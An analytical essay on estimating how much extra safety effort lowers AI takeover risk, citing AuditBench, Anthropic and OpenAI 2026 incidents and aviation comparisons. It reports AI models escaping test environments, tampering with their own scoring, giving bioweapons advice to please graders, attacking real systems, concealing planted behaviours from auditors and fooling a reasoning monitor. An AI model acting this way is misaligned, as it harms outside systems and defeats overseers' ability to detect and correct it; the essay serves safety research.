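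Some supporters of Plan A have been trying to run a survey of this type. Respondents would estimate the chance that alignment succeeds given different amounts of lead time, from none to decades. The organizers planned to ask the thinkers they most respect on the question, which would probably give a small sample of people who already talk to one another. No results appear to have been published.

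The answers would still show how much experts think extra time helps. Suppose an expert gives a 35 percent chance of success with three months of lead time, 45 percent with one year and 55 percent with four years. Each fourfold increase in lead time adds 10 percentage points, as it would if returns were logarithmic. Answers of 35, 37 and 70 percent would instead mean the expert thinks some essential piece of work takes more than a year, so a shorter delay would help very little.

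To separate the effect of lead time from that of safety compute, the survey would need to ask about four cases: a short or long lead, each with a small or large share of compute used for safety.

Forecasters sometimes give the risk of catastrophe conditional on the year in which human-level AI arrives. These forecasts can't isolate the effect of effort either. A later arrival leaves more time for research, but it may also mean different leading companies, more accidents to learn from and a different relationship between the US and China. Researchers could instead ask experts to imagine that a lottery assigns a company to low or high effort just before the dangerous period begins. The experts would then have no reason to infer that a high-effort company had unusually good leaders or a recent scare.

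Respondents to other surveys have estimated how likely it is that the future will be drastically worse because humanity did too little technical safety research. That probability is close to the risk difference, but the question doesn't specify how much research would have been enough. A low answer is also ambiguous, because someone who thinks alignment is easy and someone who thinks it is hopeless could both answer 2 percent.

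### Finding planted faults

Experiments can show what extra effort achieves on a task where the researchers already know the right answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The behaviours included flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and scepticism about AI regulation. The researchers taught each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. These combinations produced 56 models.

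The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most configurations it also had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any guess described the planted behaviour. Each configuration was tried 16 times on each model.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58 percent. It used a second AI model to write many different openings, which the audited model then continued as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot. When agents had to write the openings themselves, the tool gave no improvement. They did not use it at all in two-thirds of their attempts, so giving them the tool usually led to no extra work.

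Some tools made the audits worse. One altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, and the success rate fell to 22.3 percent. Models often reported faults they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads.

In one group of models with the planted scepticism about regulation, chat found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts and the best tool found it in 15 of 16. If attempts are independent, about 43 attempts with chat would have the same chance of success as one with the best tool. That estimate is rough because it depends on a single success, but it shows why the number of audits a company runs is a poor measure of how well it looks for such behaviour.

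How the models were trained to hide affected the agents' success rate at least as much as the choice of tools. Averaged across tools, agents succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on models taught from documents with the weaker concealment training, and 22.2 percent on models taught from conversations with the stronger training. On the latter group, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

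These rates may not carry over to stronger models. Narrow training of this sort leaves traces that may make a planted fault easier to find than one that develops gradually during ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which of their training methods best matches the difficulty of auditing future models. A stronger model might recognise the audit and behave well until it ends. The success rates also don't show how often the auditor would raise a false alarm about a sound model, because every model in the experiment had a planted fault. Anthropic says of its own alignment tests that some failures may be so rare or so recent that no benchmark for them exists.

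### Training with and without quality control

An experiment by Anthropic comes closer to comparing low and high effort. Companies train models by trial and error in environments, which are collections of tasks with automatic scoring. Some environments have faults that let a model score highly by cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that the company deliberately trained on 80 real environments that its monitoring or reviews had identified as open to cheating.

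In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems, tampered with its own scoring and gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. Because the comparison includes the same model before and after training, it is good evidence that bad training environments can cause dangerous behaviour.

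It probably exaggerates what quality control achieves in practice. When Anthropic reviewed the environments it was using in the spring, it flagged a little over 10 percent of them for problems including broken tasks and cheating, so a company that skipped the review would still have trained on mostly sound environments. A more useful experiment would train several copies of a model with 0, 5, 10 and 20 percent faulty environments and measure how often each copy did harm. Combined with the cost of the reviews, the results would show roughly how much bad behaviour a given amount of checking prevents, at least in simulations.

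### What changed after the 2026 pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic both shifted effort towards safety and security during 2026, which might seem to offer a natural experiment. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It paused again in September after a research model gained limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during that pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and escape routes to the internet, which OpenAI then fixed.

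The pauses therefore produced safety work, but they reduced capability research less than the word "pause" suggests. In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model at the time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training it analysed fell by 59.2 percent in the following week, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the loss. Those figures imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the total and that the total fell by only about 2 percent, so a study that treated that week as a halt in training would be mistaken.

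Anthropic began its largest shift in early April, before the July disclosures. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, rotated some researchers into safeguards and security, and paused most new product features. Teams had to meet strict criteria before going back, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic also froze changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the review process.

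The company says this work did not cover evaluations, particularly those run by outside partners, where its models broke into real systems. Counting the reassigned engineers would have shown a big increase in effort but not this gap.

Neither company appears to have published an incident rate for comparable work before and after its changes. The closest evidence is a set of simulated tests from Anthropic. In a replica of one incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A second simulation replayed a July test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 tried to attack a real GitHub project. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 percent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 percent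 for three other models.

Part of that improvement comes from the choice of baseline. Mythos 5 performed unusually badly, and these tests recreate situations in which it had already misbehaved, so almost any model would look better by comparison. In a replay of its package-uploading incident, several older models also refrained from the harmful action more often than it did. Opus 5 did worse than the original model in a replay of another incident. The newer models took harmful actions only after their output correctly described the environment as simulated, so the 30 percent figure may be too high or too low for the real internet.

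Anthropic suspects that better training environments explain the progress. Some evidence supports this, since more alignment training reduced one of the underlying faults, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing. But the models also differ in size, training data and ability. To show that the April overhaul caused the progress, Anthropic would have to train otherwise identical models with the old and new environments.

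At least one published measure got worse. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to the Japanese outlet ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*. The rating was still "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November, as Zvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The rise doesn't show that the extra effort failed, because more capable models can do more damage and the company had looked harder for problems. Without the effort, the rating might have risen further.

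Changes in reporting can obscure any real change in the number of incidents. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, or 21 per million. Its wider search covered about 481 million and found four, or 0.008 per million. The apparent rate fell more than 2,500-fold because the wider search included a huge amount of ordinary work. OpenAI's review led the company to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That count can't be converted to a rate because there is no total to divide it by, and it could grow simply because the review continues.

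The cleanest evidence from inside the companies comes from testing safeguards on past incidents that happened without them. Anthropic ran its newer monitors on the records of its three main incidents. The live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the classifiers that ship with Fable 5 would have blocked all three. A different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. These results show which safeguards would have worked against known failures, but a new kind of failure could still get past all of them.

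### What aviation can and cannot show

Aviation has a long record of both accidents and safe flights, which AI safety lacks. Suppose a hypothetical industry has 40 million flights and 20 fatal accidents a year, and a new safety programme halves the accident rate. There would be about 40 accidents in the two years before the change and 20 in the two years after. If the programme had no effect, a gap that large would appear less than 2 percent of the time.

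Even that record wouldn't show what a dollar of safety spending buys. Airlines and manufacturers spread safety costs over aircraft design, maintenance, pilot training and other areas, and engines and navigation improve in the same years. Analysts get a better answer when airlines adopt one device at different times, because the late adopters show what would have happened without it. AI developers could do the same by introducing a new monitor to randomly chosen internal teams first and comparing serious violations across teams for a few months. They would then need to review every team's transcripts in the same way, or the monitored teams would seem worse merely because more of their violations were caught.

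The comparison with aviation fails for AI takeover, because an irreversible loss of control would end the record at the first event, leaving too little data to estimate a rate. AI developers also replace their models within months, whereas one type of aircraft flies for decades, so a model's safety record can be out of date before it is long enough to be informative.

Nuclear engineers partly make up for the lack of accidents by studying near misses and estimating how likely each was to have ended in damage to the reactor core. They can do this because they know most of the physical steps between a failed pump and a damaged core. Nobody has a comparable account of the steps between an agent uploading a malicious package and AI systems taking control from governments, so researchers can't yet use the 2026 incidents to estimate the probability of a takeover.

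### A workable estimate

An estimate of the risk difference should start with two regimes that differ only in safety effort. For example, one company uses 5 percent of its compute for safety and the other uses 20 percent, with safety staff in the same proportion. The second company takes the extra compute from what it would have used to serve customers. Over 18 months, both companies have the same rivals, reach each level of capability on the same date, and follow the same rule about when to stop. Testing a different schedule or stopping rule would require a separate comparison.

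A panel including people who variously expect alignment to be easy, hard or impossible would then estimate the risk under each regime, using the lottery wording. Each member would also predict results that researchers can measure within a year, such as how many planted faults auditors find with each budget, how often the next model does harm in a replayed incident, and what fraction of violations a monitor catches. A forecaster whose predictions are badly wrong should also revise their estimate of takeover risk or explain why the errors don't affect it.

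The measurements can also show whether a forecaster's two risks are plausible. Let q be the chance that a serious fault arises and would lead to takeover if auditors missed it. If developers fix every fault they find and effort helps only through auditing, then

risk difference = q × (detection rate with high effort − detection rate with low effort).

The table uses an invented value of 60 percent for q. It also uses results from *AuditBench*, with chat alone counted as low effort and the best tool as high effort.

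| If real faults are as hard to find as those in | Gain in detection | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|
| Models taught from documents, weaker concealment | 46 points | 28 points |
| All 56 models | 22.5 points | 13.5 points |
| Models taught from conversations, stronger concealment | At most 2.1 points | At most 1.3 points |

A forecaster who accepts that value of q and expects high effort to lower the risk by 40 points would need detection to rise by 67 points, far more than the best tool achieved on average even in the easiest group. The forecaster could reasonably answer that high effort prevents many faults from arising, or that monitors stop the ones auditors miss, and researchers could test those claims too. The table doesn't show which row resembles future models, and the published range should reflect that uncertainty.

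The range should come from the differences between each person's two estimates, because subtracting one group median from another can mislead. Suppose three experts think high effort would lower the risk from 90 to 85 percent, from 50 to 20 and from 10 to 9. The median risk falls by 30 points, from 50 to 20 percent, but the median of the three individual drops is only 5 points. Publishing all three pairs would show readers that one expert accounts for nearly all of the apparent benefit.
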